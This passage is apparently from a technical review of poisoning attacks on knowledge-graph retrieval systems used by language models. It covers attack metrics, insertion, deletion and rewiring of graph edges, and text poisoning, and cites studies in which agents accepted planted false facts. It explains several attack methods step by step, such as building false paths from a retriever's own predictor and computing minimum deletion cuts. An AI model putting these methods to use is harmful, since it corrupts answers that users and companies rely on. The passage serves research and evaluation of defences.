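The targeted attack success rate is the share of questions for which the system gives a planted answer:

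$$\text{ASR}_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[P_i \cap \hat{A}_i \neq \emptyset]$$

The untargeted rate counts any failure, meaning that no true answer appears:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[P_i \cap A_i = \emptyset]$$

The two measures can differ a good deal. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o mini gave the planted answer to 62% of questions, the right answer to 27%, and some other response to 11%. The attack therefore scores 62% if only planted answers count as success, and 73% if any response other than the right answer counts.

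Exact match and F1 measure the quality of the answers, and the harm is the difference between their values before and after the attack:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[P_i = A_i], \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{2\,|P_i \cap A_i|}{|P_i| + |A_i|}$$

Zhao and colleagues add measures of how prominent the planted answers are. Attack-oriented precision is the average share of the output that they make up, and attack-oriented mean reciprocal rank is higher when they come earlier in the list:

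$$\text{A-Precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|P_i \cap \hat{A}_i|}{|P_i|}, \qquad \text{A-MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

Here $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the first planted answer. If there is none, the question contributes 0.

The question about *Manchester by the Sea* shows how these measures score the same output. The true answer is the United States, and the planted answer is the United Kingdom.

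| System's answer | Exact match | F1 | Untargeted success | Targeted success | A-Precision | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States, United Kingdom | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom, United States | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Exact match is the strictest of these measures, because one extra answer reduces it to zero. Zhao and colleagues found that RoG's exact match on WebQSP fell by 81% of its original value, and they concluded that the attack had corrupted about 81% of the questions RoG used to get right. But the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 86% to 76%. In many cases, RoG must have kept a correct answer but added wrong ones or left out other correct ones.

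Two further measures separate the stages of the system. Let $G_i$ be the facts retrieved for question $i$, and $\hat{T}_i$ the false triples that lead to a planted answer. Then the attack retrieved ratio (A-RR) is the share of questions for which retrieval returns such a triple, and the attack generated ratio (A-GR) is the share of those questions for which the planted answer appears in the output:

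$$\text{A-RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[G_i \cap \hat{T}_i \neq \emptyset], \qquad \text{A-GR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[G_i \cap \hat{T}_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } P_i \cap \hat{A}_i \neq \emptyset]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[G_i \cap \hat{T}_i \neq \emptyset]}$$

A-GR is the usual proxy for the share of questions where the model used the false facts, but the model might have made the same mistake without them. Rerunning the question with only the false triples removed from the prompt would show whether they caused the mistake.

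The last measure is the accuracy lost on a set $U$ of questions that the attacker did not target, where $\hat{G}$ is the edited graph:

$$\text{Loss}_U = \text{Acc}(U; G) - \text{Acc}(U; \hat{G})$$

A low loss makes the attack harder to notice. A useful test includes questions that share a bridge with the targeted ones, as the two films do, as well as unrelated questions. Measuring this loss requires one shared graph rather than a separate excerpt for each question.

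The same metric name can mean different things in different studies. Zhang and colleagues also report an "F1", but theirs measures how well the attack gets its planted texts retrieved, so a high value is good for the attacker.

### A hundred questions, twenty already missed

A system might answer 80 of 100 test questions correctly on the unedited graph. After the attack, it might still miss the other 20 and also miss 30 of the 80 it had answered correctly.

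| | Attack that breaks 30 answers | Attack that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the attack, out of all 100 | 50% | 20% |
| Newly wrong, out of the 80 once right | 37.5% | 0% |
| Fall in accuracy | 30 points | 0 points |

The first row is the untargeted rate as defined above. It includes 20 failures that would have happened without the attack, so even a useless attack would have a success rate of 20%. The second row is fairer, but it requires the tester to record the result for every question before and after the attack, since the totals alone don't show how many answers changed from wrong to right.

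The distortion is larger on hard questions. When Zhao and colleagues ran SubgraphRAG with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the unedited CWQ data, it gave at least one correct answer to 57% of questions, so an attack with no effect would still score 43% on the untargeted rate.

A targeted rate can include the 20 missed questions, provided the system wasn't already giving the planted answer. Zhang and colleagues chose their 100 targeted questions to meet that condition. Zhao and colleagues' table of attack-oriented scores has no column for the unedited graph, but the systems may have given some of the planted answers before the attack, because GPT-4 chose those answers for being easy to confuse with the truth.

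### When the model answers from memory

Suppose a different attack on the same 100 questions deletes a necessary fact for each of the 80 that the system used to answer correctly. If the language model can still produce 50 of those answers from its training, accuracy falls to 50%, as it did under the previous attack. Checking only the answers would suggest that the attack broke 30 questions, even though retrieval failed on all 80.

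A separate score for retrieval, as TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose, would reveal this. Where the correct reasoning path is known, as in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a tester can check directly whether the retriever returned the triples on that path. Otherwise, it helps to ask the model the same questions without the graph and report results separately for those it can and can't answer alone. Results on the questions it can't answer alone are a better guide to how a system would handle a company's private records. Stronger models tend to know more of the answers to public test questions, so the same attack can look weaker each year even though the retriever is no safer.

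### Controls

Besides the unedited graph, a test needs three comparisons:

- **Random edits of the same size.** For each question, Zhao and colleagues took triples attached to the topic entity and swapped the other end for a random entity, up to the same limit of 20. On CWQ, the share of questions for which RoG gave at least one correct answer fell from 65% to 56% with random edits and to 48% with the real attack. About half of the damage therefore needed no skill in choosing the edges. On WebQSP, random edits cost RoG only about one point, against ten for the attack.
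- **The same model with no graph.** This shows how many answers come from memory. If the attacked system does worse than the model alone, the graph has become a liability.
- **Repeated runs.** Language models can answer differently each time, so Zhang and colleagues ran every test five times and averaged the results. For graphs built from text, the extraction step varies too, and the tester should rebuild the graph from the untouched documents several times to see how much it changes without an attacker.

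Repeating a test doesn't make up for a small number of questions. In the example, 30 of 80 answers changed, which is 37.5%, but with a different sample of 80 similar questions the figure could easily fall between about 27% and 48%. Running the same 80 questions five times barely narrows that range, and narrowing it substantially requires more questions.

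## Adding false edges

Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed test of added edges. Their attacker knows the question but not its answer, and must build every false triple from entities and relations already in the graph. The researchers attacked RoG, GCR, SubgraphRAG and G-Retriever on WebQSP, and all but G-Retriever on CWQ, where it would have needed more than 100 hours of processing.

### Building a path to a wrong answer

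The attack adds false final edges to paths that the retriever is likely to follow anyway. GPT-4 suggests wrong answers of the right type, and the attacker compares them with names in the graph until there are five matches. RoG's path-predicting model supplies likely relation paths for the question. The attacker follows each path from the topic entity, stops one step before the end, and adds an edge with the path's last relation to connect that point to a wrong answer.

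In the small film graph, the first two steps of the relation path (filmed in, located in, part of) lead from *Manchester by the Sea* to Massachusetts. The attacker would therefore add edges such as (Massachusetts, part of, United Kingdom) and (Massachusetts, part of, Canada). These are much less plausible than the edge between Manchester and England that Zhao and colleagues use as their illustration. Every name in them already appears in the graph, but a volunteer who read one would probably spot the mistake.

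Sometimes a relation path cannot be completed because the graph is too sparse. The attacker then picks a random entity as a bridge and adds the edges on both sides of it. The attacker can add up to four triples per wrong answer, or 20 per question.

### Results on four systems

To generate answers, RoG and G-Retriever used their own fine-tuned models (RoG's is based on Llama 2 7B), while GCR and SubgraphRAG used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The random edits in the table are the control described earlier. All scores are percentages.

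| System and questions | F1, unedited | F1, random edits | F1, attack | Exact match, unedited | Exact match, random edits | Exact match, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 70.34 | 67.38 | 38.06 | 45.76 | 40.91 | 8.85 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 71.07 | 70.11 | 63.94 | 44.29 | 43.98 | 34.52 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 66.94 | 66.06 | 50.22 | 51.29 | 49.69 | 27.52 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 52.39 | 52.20 | 46.31 | 31.88 | 31.63 | 25.86 |
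| RoG, CWQ | 54.86 | 49.83 | 36.45 | 47.18 | 42.91 | 26.71 |
| GCR, CWQ | 52.31 | 50.02 | 46.93 | 36.82 | 35.15 | 31.44 |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 49.74 | 47.38 | 41.82 | 41.57 | 39.51 | 32.91 |

Random edits lowered RoG's F1 on WebQSP by 3 points, while the attack lowered it by 32. The difference is again smaller on CWQ, where GCR lost 2.3 points to random edits and 5.4 to the attack, so random edits did more than 40% as much damage. These random edits do some harm because they keep the relation. For example, a random second filming location is still a candidate answer to a question about where the crew shot the film.

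SubgraphRAG's exact match score fell by 46% on WebQSP and 21% on CWQ, relative to its original scores. Zhao and colleagues report drops of 65% and 34% in one passage, but those figures don't match their results table.

Precision and recall confirm that RoG mostly added wrong answers rather than losing right ones. Its precision on WebQSP fell from 74% to 34%, while its recall (the share of true answers it returned) fell only from 76% to 64%. One of the paper's examples is a question about the languages spoken in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, to a government post. The answer key lists five languages, and before the attack RoG gave one of them, Spanish. After the attack, it retrieved seven paths, six of which led to Italian, French, Dutch, Portuguese or German, and it answered "Italian, German, French, Spanish". The F1 for this question fell from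 0.33 to 0.22. Exact match was zero both times, and a measure of whether any right answer appears would not have changed either.

Raising the budget above four triples per wrong answer had little further effect on RoG or GCR. By that point RoG already gave few exactly correct answers, and extra triples mainly moved the planted answers higher in its list.

### Retrieved but not always used

Zhao and colleagues measured the two stages separately for RoG and SubgraphRAG. In both systems, retrieval returned at least one false triple leading to a planted answer for over 90% of the attacked questions. This is unsurprising for RoG, because it follows every edge that fits its predicted paths, and the attacker got those paths from RoG's own predictor. SubgraphRAG caps the number of triples it retrieves, but the false ones lie close to the topic entity and have relations that suit the question.

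The generators used the false triples less often. SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer for only about half of the CWQ questions for which it had retrieved one. When planted answers did appear in the output, they usually made up a large part of it. In the Bachelet example, RoG retrieved paths to Dutch and Portuguese but left both languages out of its answer.

The paper doesn't report the targeted attack success rate, but a minimum can be worked out from its other measures. No question adds more than 1 to the mean reciprocal rank or to attack-oriented precision, and a question without a planted answer adds nothing. Neither average can therefore exceed the share of questions with a planted answer in the output, and the higher of the two gives these minimums:

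| System | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| RoG | 56% | 48% |
| SubgraphRAG | 27% | 31% |
| GCR | 18% | 22% |
| G-Retriever | 17% | not tested |

GCR and SubgraphRAG lost less F1 on CWQ than on WebQSP, but the planted answers were more prominent on CWQ by all three of the paper's attack-oriented measures. This is probably because both systems already missed many CWQ questions. Replacing a wrong answer with the planted one does not lower accuracy, so accuracy on hard questions can fall only slightly even when the attacker controls many of the answers.

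### Why GCR lost less than RoG

GCR's F1 fell by 10% of its original value on both question sets, compared with 46% and 34% for RoG. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GCR benefits from using a general-purpose model for the final choice, whereas RoG relies on one tuned model throughout.

Another of their experiments suggests this is at most part of the explanation. They kept RoG's retrieved paths but replaced its generator with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which makes the final choice in GCR. RoG's F1 on WebQSP still fell from 56.5 to 36.2, a loss of 36%. Since both systems then used the same final model, much of the difference between them must come from what reaches that model. RoG passes on every path that fits its plans, while GCR passes on only ten. Many of the false endings may drop out at that step, though Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how many false triples GCR retrieved.

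The attacker also used RoG's own path predictor, and GCR's tuned model may prefer different paths. An attacker who used GCR's predictor might do more damage to GCR. Until someone runs that test, part of GCR's apparent robustness could be due to the attack having been built around RoG.

GCR's two-hop search limit may help a little on CWQ, because GCR can't reach a false edge at the end of a three-hop path, though it can't reach the true one either. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) reports that, with no attack, GCR does worse than RoG on every type of question that needs more than two hops, and on some that need only two. The limit can't explain the results on WebQSP, where no question needs more than two hops.

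G-Retriever's small drop in scores is harder to interpret, because its scores were the lowest to begin with and nobody measured how often it retrieved the false triples. It may have retrieved them with little effect on its answers, or it may never have retrieved them.

### Are models tuned on graphs more fragile?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that training a model on graph data improves its answers but tends to make it more vulnerable to false triples. They base this on RoG with six generators, all given the same retrieved paths from WebQSP. In the table below, the last three columns give each loss as a share of the original score. A "correct first answer" means the first answer in the list is right.

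| Generator | F1, unedited | F1, attack | F1 points lost | F1 lost | Exact match lost | Correct first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG's tuned model | 70.3 | 38.1 | 32.3 | 46% | 81% | 39% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 41.0 | 22.8 | 18.2 | 44% | 97% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.2 | 32.0 | 22.2 | 41% | 78% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.5 | 36.2 | 20.3 | 36% | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 24.0 | 39% | 78% | 47% |
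| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 43% | 72% | 44% |

The claim holds in absolute terms, since the tuned model lost the most points on F1, exact match and correct first answers. But it started with the highest scores, so it had the most to lose. Llama 2 7B Chat started with an F1 of only 41, so it couldn't have lost 45 points.

The evidence is weak in relative terms. The tuned model lost the largest share of its F1, but only about one and a half percentage points more than Llama 2 7B Chat, the closest model here to an untuned version. It kept a larger share of its exact matches and correct first answers than Llama 2 7B Chat did. Under attack, it still had the highest F1 of the six models and the most correct first answers. Replacing it with GPT-4 for safety would have lowered F1 slightly under attack and much more without an attack.

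A fairer comparison would use only the questions that all six models answered correctly before the attack, so that each starts from the same accuracy. The published averages don't allow this.

### When false triples outnumber true ones

Later work used far more false triples for a different purpose. In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) propose that the owner of a private graph fill it with false facts so that a stolen copy is useless. Every node and edge carries an encrypted label. The owner's system uses a secret key to remove the false ones before passing data to the language model, while a thief without the key gets the false facts along with the true ones.

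Their method first finds a small set of nodes such that every edge in the graph touches at least one of them. For each of these nodes, it generates two kinds of candidates: a false edge chosen by a model that predicts likely missing links, and an invented node that copies all the real node's connections. It then tries the candidates in a question answering system and keeps the one that changes the answers most.

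With the stolen graph, the system gave wrong answers to between 94.3% and 95.6% of the questions it had answered correctly with the clean graph. This range covers four question sets and four generators: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B. Retrieval returned false material for every question. With Microsoft GraphRAG, about 92% of correct answers still became wrong.

These figures are much higher than those of Zhao and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues also added much more false material. In MetaQA, a set of questions about films, they added 252,145 false triples to 134,741 true ones. Their main system also retrieves everything relevant around the matched entities instead of a limited selection, so false material attached to those entities almost certainly reached the model. Choosing false items at random from the candidates, instead of picking the most disruptive, lowered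 the success rate by only 10–15%.

The headline figure also depends on how a wrong answer is defined. A language model compared each new answer with the original, and an answer that added a false item to the true ones could count as wrong. In one example, the correct genres "Drama, Thriller" became "Thriller, Drama, Comedy". On MetaQA, 56.6% of the wrong answers still contained the correct fact, 24.7% were entirely wrong, and in the other 18.7% the model declined to answer. Only about 41% of the originally correct answers therefore lost the true fact, which is a serious failure rate but less than half the headline figure. As in RoG's results, the true answer often appears alongside false ones.

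### Tests on newer models

Newer models than the ones Zhao and colleagues tested ignore bad evidence more reliably when the extra facts are irrelevant. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave models 50 triples for each of 125 Wikidata questions. Canedo kept the triples needed for the answer and replaced the rest, in stages, with facts about unrelated entities. Average F1 across four models was 57.9 before the replacement and 58.3 after. The full study used six models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

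The extra facts were true and nobody chose them to mislead, so this was not an attack. But the result suggests that an attacker gains little by adding unrelated material unless it pushes the true path out of the prompt. When Canedo replaced all the triples, including the answer path, average F1 across the six models fell from 62.7 to 23.1, even though the instructions allowed the models to use their own knowledge. Almost all the remaining score came from questions the models could answer without a graph, on which they scored 55.1, compared with 0.6 on the others.

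False facts aimed directly at the question can change the answer. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) attacked a private graph of about 42 million nodes that describes a company's software, with functions as nodes and the calls between them as edges. AI agents query it to answer programmers' questions. They added three invented functions, connected so that user input appeared to pass through a nonexistent safety check before it reached a database. Before the edit, the agent replied that it couldn't confirm any check, but afterwards it reported that the risk appeared to be under control.

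They then put a yes-or-no question about this risk 30 times to each of nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One run timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers came with caveats, and not counting those as acceptances would lower its rate to 80%. In a second scenario, the attack added a fake newer version of a software package and succeeded in all 270 runs. The genuine package was also in the graph, but an agent looking for the latest version had good reason to pick the higher number.

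Several conditions made these attacks easier than those of Zhao and colleagues. The attacker could write to the database and create new entities. No model could have learned the private code in training, and in the first scenario the graph contained no true fact that contradicted the false one. All 269 runs repeated the same question about the same edit, so their consistent result doesn't establish how often other edits would work.

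The result also depended heavily on wording and presentation. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked for an open-ended security analysis instead of a yes or no, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three models never accepted false functions with crude names, but accepted them in 15–32% of runs when the functions had better names and small inconsistencies, such as a wrong file extension. The models also mostly rejected invented examples of obviously insecure code, with acceptance of 0–20%, because they recognised the code as bad practice.

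GPT-5.1 rejected the false claim every time when the researchers pasted the facts into the prompt as text, but accepted it every time when a database tool returned the same facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted the claim almost every time either way. A test that pastes triples into a prompt could therefore make a vulnerable agent look safe.

### A deletion attack for comparison

In *LoSA*, Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues at Paderborn University (2025) tested an attack that only deletes triples. The target was MST5, one of the systems that return the result of a database query as the answer without checking it.

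Unlike the attacker in the insertion study, Pokharel and colleagues' attacker runs the correct query first and so knows the right answer. The attacker then deletes up to $k$ triples that contain that answer and use a relation from the query. They started with 486 questions and kept the 208 that had a usable query and an entity as the answer. They tested these questions on a 2016 copy of DBpedia (a graph extracted from Wikipedia) and a 2020 copy of Wikidata. An attack counted as successful only if the system gave a different answer, so giving no answer didn't count.

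| Triples deleted, at most | Success on DBpedia | Success on Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.9% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 9.9% |
| 11 | 23.1% | 8.9% |

If empty answers also count as successes, the rates rise to about 70% on DBpedia and 60% on Wikidata. Empty answers therefore made up at least half of the failures on DBpedia and about four fifths of those on Wikidata, as one would expect from a query that needs a particular edge.

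A deletion produces a wrong answer only if something else in the graph fits the query. Questions with words such as "longest" or "oldest" were among the most vulnerable, probably because removing the record holder's entry makes the runner-up the answer. The attacker doesn't choose that answer, but can point an added edge to any entity. Pokharel and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success rates on Wikidata partly to its redundancy, which leaves other routes to the correct answer. They also report that going beyond seven deletions mostly produced more empty answers, so the success rate fell.

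## Removing and rewiring edges

Pokharel and colleagues' deletions failed more often on Wikidata partly because the graph contained other routes to the same answer. A tester can count those routes before running any attack to find how many deletions would cut the answer off.

### How many deletions separate a question from its answer

Two routes are edge-disjoint if they share no edge. Menger's theorem (1927) states that the smallest number of edges whose removal disconnects two nodes equals the largest number of edge-disjoint routes between them. The attacker needs at least one deletion per route, because each deletion breaks at most one of them. The theorem guarantees that one per route is also enough if the attacker picks the right edges.

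The film graph shows how this works, following each edge in its stated direction:

| Topic entity | Routes to the United States | Edge-disjoint routes | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jaws* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Manchester by the Sea* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Manchester by the Sea*, with Gloucester added | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, the graph also records scenes shot in Gloucester, which is in Massachusetts too. This gives the film a third route, but that route shares the edge from Massachusetts to the United States with the route through Manchester. An attacker who deletes that edge breaks both, so the extra filming location adds no protection. Counting routes without checking for shared edges makes a graph look more redundant than it is.

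The number of deletions needed also can't exceed the degree of the node at either end, because an attacker can always isolate a node by deleting all its edges. In a graph of all films, the United States would have thousands of edges, but a little-known film might have three. Deleting those three would cut the film off from the answer, however well connected the answer is.

Standard algorithms find the smallest cut quickly, so a tester can calculate it for every question in a test set. Its size is an upper limit on the number of deletions the attacker needs, because retrievers don't explore every route. If RoG predicts only the filming plan for *Manchester by the Sea*, one deletion leaves it with no route to the answer. For a retriever with a hop limit, the equality in Menger's theorem can fail, and the attacker may need more deletions than there are disjoint routes within the limit, though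 never more than the full cut. A language model that has memorized the answer may still give it after every route is gone.

### Making a chosen path the shortest

Cutting off the right answer doesn't determine what replaces it. Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *PATHATTACK*, studied a more controlled attack on networks such as roads, in which somebody deletes edges so that traffic takes a particular route, perhaps along a toll road they own. They named the problem "force path cut". Each edge $e$ has a length $w(e)$ and a removal cost $c(e)$. Given a start $s$, a destination $t$, a chosen path $p^*$ and a budget $b$, the attacker looks for a set of edges $E'$ such that

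$$\sum_{e \in E'} c(e) \le b \quad \text{and } p^* \text{ is the only shortest path from } s \text{ to } t \text{ in } (V, E \setminus E')$$

where $V$ is the set of nodes and $E$ the set of edges.

If every edge in the film graph has length 1, the shortest route from *Manchester by the Sea* to the United States runs through the director and has two edges. Deleting either edge makes the three-edge filming route the shortest. This changes the path that supports the answer but not the answer itself.

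To steer a system towards a wrong country, the attacker can adapt the method slightly by connecting every country to an artificial end node, with edges that the attack can't delete, and choosing a path that goes through the wrong country. Suppose somebody has already added the false edge from Manchester to England. The United Kingdom is then three edges from the film, and two deletions make it the nearest country. One breaks the director's route, and the other breaks the true filming route somewhere after Manchester. The edge from the film to Manchester has to stay because the false path uses it too.

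Finding the lowest-cost deletions is a version of the set cover problem. The attacker lists every competing path that is no longer than $p^*$, notes which of these paths each edge would break, and looks for the lowest-cost set of edges that breaks them all without touching $p^*$. Miller and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete. In a follow-up, *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges*, Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2022) proved the stronger result that it is APX-hard, even when all lengths and all costs are equal. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution with a cost arbitrarily close to the minimum.

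The difficulty of force path cut is surprising at first, because disconnecting two nodes is easy. The proof links it to the problem of separating three nodes from one another, which is hard. It takes any network with three such nodes and adds many long detours between them, plus one path slightly shorter than the detours combined. That path becomes the shortest only if no connection between any two of the three nodes remains in the original network. Any method that solves force path cut would therefore also solve the three-node problem.

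The problem's worst-case difficulty gives an operator little protection in practice. A fully connected network of $N$ nodes can have $(N-2)!$ competing paths of a single length, but Miller and colleagues' algorithm doesn't list them all. It selects edges to delete, finds the shortest competing path that remains, adds that path to its list and repeats. It guarantees a deletion cost within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, and its best version found the minimum in over 98% of more than 20,000 experiments.

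These results assume that the attacker can see the whole graph and that the system favors short paths. They apply most directly to retrievers such as G-Retriever, which penalizes each edge it includes. RoG follows relation labels regardless of path length, so an attacker would have to delete edges along the relation paths it predicts instead.

### Losing the facts next to the answer

Most measurements of edge deletion come from research on incomplete graphs, where researchers delete edges to simulate facts that nobody entered or that an extraction model missed. They don't choose the deletions to mislead a particular system, but the results still help locate the edges that matter most.

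Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, used 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, a dataset from the same paper that found so many errors in the WebQSP and CWQ answer keys. Each question comes with a small graph of supporting evidence. They deleted up to 30% of its edges in four ways:

- **Random:** any edges.
- **Near the topic entity:** edges attached to the topic entity but not to an answer.
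- **By relation:** all edges with the most common relation, then the next most common, until the budget ran out.
- **Near the answer:** edges attached to an answer, then edges one step further away.

The table gives F1 with the complete evidence and the points lost under each kind of deletion for nine of the 13 systems. A negative loss means the score improved. MindMap, Think-on-Graph and Generate-on-Graph all used Qwen2.5 7B as their language model. The bottom four models received the evidence directly in the prompt.

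| System | Complete | Random | Near topic entity | By relation | Near answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev (trained on graph questions) | 80.8 | 4.5 | −1.2 | 2.7 | 11.9 |
| NSM (trained on graph questions) | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | −5.2 | 12.1 |
| MindMap | 46.2 | 10.1 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
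| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 6.1 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 15.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 13.3 |

Deleting facts near the answer did the most damage to all 13 systems. For the trained systems and the plain language models, it caused 1.9 to 6.4 times the loss from random deletion. For the agents and the other prompting methods, it caused only 1.3 to 1.7 times the loss from random deletion, partly because random deletion already hurt many of them more.

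Deleting edges near the topic entity often had no effect, and it raised NSM's F1 from 46.7 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these edges distract the systems. However, when a question had fewer edges of the required kind than the budget allowed, they deleted fewer, so the effects may have been mild partly because there were fewer deletions.

The damage also depended on how much evidence a question had. Deletions near the answer lowered the four plain language models' scores by an average of 26.7 points on questions with small evidence graphs and 7.4 points on those with large ones, even though deleting 30% of the edges removes more of them from a large graph. This is to be expected from Menger's theorem if large graphs contain more disjoint routes, but Wang and colleagues didn't count the routes. Scores fell by 30.2 points on questions with several answers, about twice the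 drop on questions with one.

Deleting the edges nearest the answer resembles an attack by someone who knows the answer. In an evidence graph of four edges, the 30% budget removes only the edge nearest the answer. But an attacker who knew the answer would look for the edge that no other path can replace, which isn't always the nearest one. An attacker who doesn't know the answer, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' study, couldn't target these deletions.

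Even after the most damaging deletions, the plain language models kept at least three quarters of their original F1. They may have answered some questions from memory and others from evidence left in the graph. These explanations are hard to separate because the results table has no scores for the same models without a graph.

### Random loss in graphs built from text

Random deletion has a different effect on systems that can go back to the original documents. In *A2RAG*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted random nodes and their edges from graphs built from text, but left the text untouched, to imitate extraction loss, where the graph lacks information that the documents contain. They tested 200 questions from each of two datasets, with GPT-4o mini as the language model. Recall@5 in the table is the percentage of the necessary evidence that appears among the first five items retrieved.

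| System | HotpotQA, intact graph | HotpotQA, 40% deleted | 2WikiMultiHopQA, intact graph | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 67.5 | 44.5 | 63.8 | 41.0 |
| A2RAG | 73.6 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 55.4 |
| Text search without a graph | 59.0 | 58.0 | 54.2 | 53.4 |

LightRAG found more of the evidence than plain text search when the graph was intact, but much less when 40% of the nodes were missing, so the operator would have been better off without the graph. A2RAG uses the graph to find the relevant part of the collection and can then retrieve the original passages. It lost about 14 points on each dataset and ended up only slightly ahead of text search. Text search doesn't use the graph, so its drop of about a point roughly indicates the noise in these figures.

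Randomly deleting 40% of a graph's nodes should remove nearly two thirds of its edges. An edge survives only if both its ends do, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Deleting 40% of edges would therefore do much less damage.

These curves are a poor guide to the number of edges an attacker would need to remove, because a system can score well with a tenth of its graph missing and still lose a particular answer to a single edit. If a question has only one route to its answer, three edges long, as with *Jaws*, random deletion would have to remove about 21% of all edges to have an even chance of breaking that route. In one of the Freebase excerpts of about 4,200 triples, that is roughly 870 deletions, while an attacker who knows the route needs only one.

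Recall@5 also measures only retrieval. With the intact HotpotQA graph, A2RAG retrieved more of the evidence than the best version of LightRAG, but its answers scored lower (an F1 of 43.7 against 46.5). The same loss of recall may therefore lead to more wrong answers in one system than in another.

### Turning a true route into a false one

An attacker can rewire edges to redirect routes instead of cutting them. To make both routes from *Manchester by the Sea* lead to the United Kingdom instead of the United States, the attacker has to rewire two edges, so that Massachusetts is part of the United Kingdom and Kenneth Lonergan is a UK citizen.

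The minimum number of rewirings is again the number of edge-disjoint routes, since each true route has to lose at least one edge. Bridges can reduce the number of rewirings needed to attack several questions, because those questions may depend on the same edge. Rewiring the Massachusetts edge also changes the answer for *Jaws*, which the attacker may not have been targeting. This side effect could reveal the attack, or it could be the purpose if the attacker wants as many wrong answers as possible.

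Attackers who can't edit the graph can try to rewire it by altering its source documents. *LogicPoison*, a 2026 ACL conference paper, swaps entities of the same type in the text. It targets entities that are hubs in the graph or bridges for particular questions, so that chains of reasoning look valid but lead to dead ends. Hubs are useful targets because many chains pass through them and because they influence how some retrievers rank facts.

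In the film graph, a passage could place Manchester in Ontario instead of Massachusetts. A check on entity types would not catch this, because a town can be in a province. The system could follow the chain from the film to Manchester to Ontario, but it would stop there because the graph has no edge from Ontario to a country. But if the attacker consistently swapped the two names in every document, the graph would also record Ontario as part of the United States, and the answer to the question about the country would stay the same.

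The change to the graph can be much larger than the change to the text. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), the edges of the clean and poisoned graphs had a Jaccard similarity of 0.0789 after one text attack on LightRAG, meaning that fewer than 8% of all the edges across the two graphs appeared in both. Rebuilding the graph from the untouched text would show how much of this difference is ordinary variation between runs.

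### Wrong relations and missing relations

An attacker can also keep both ends of an edge and change the relation between them. In *ARIA*, Cao, Van Durme and colleagues (2026) tried this on a system that answers questions about making new materials. The system uses DeepSeek-R1 8B and a graph built from scientific papers, which links processing conditions to a material's structure, and structure to properties such as conductivity.

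ARIA uses the graph directly when it contains a complete chain from process to property. Otherwise it reasons from similar materials, and if it can't find any, it relies on the model's own knowledge. This made random deletion surprisingly harmless:

| Edges deleted | Score (0 to 1) | Questions answered from a complete chain | From similar materials | From the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
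| 0% | 0.753 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.710 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.701 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.662 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.522 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| No graph | 0.467 | – | – | – |

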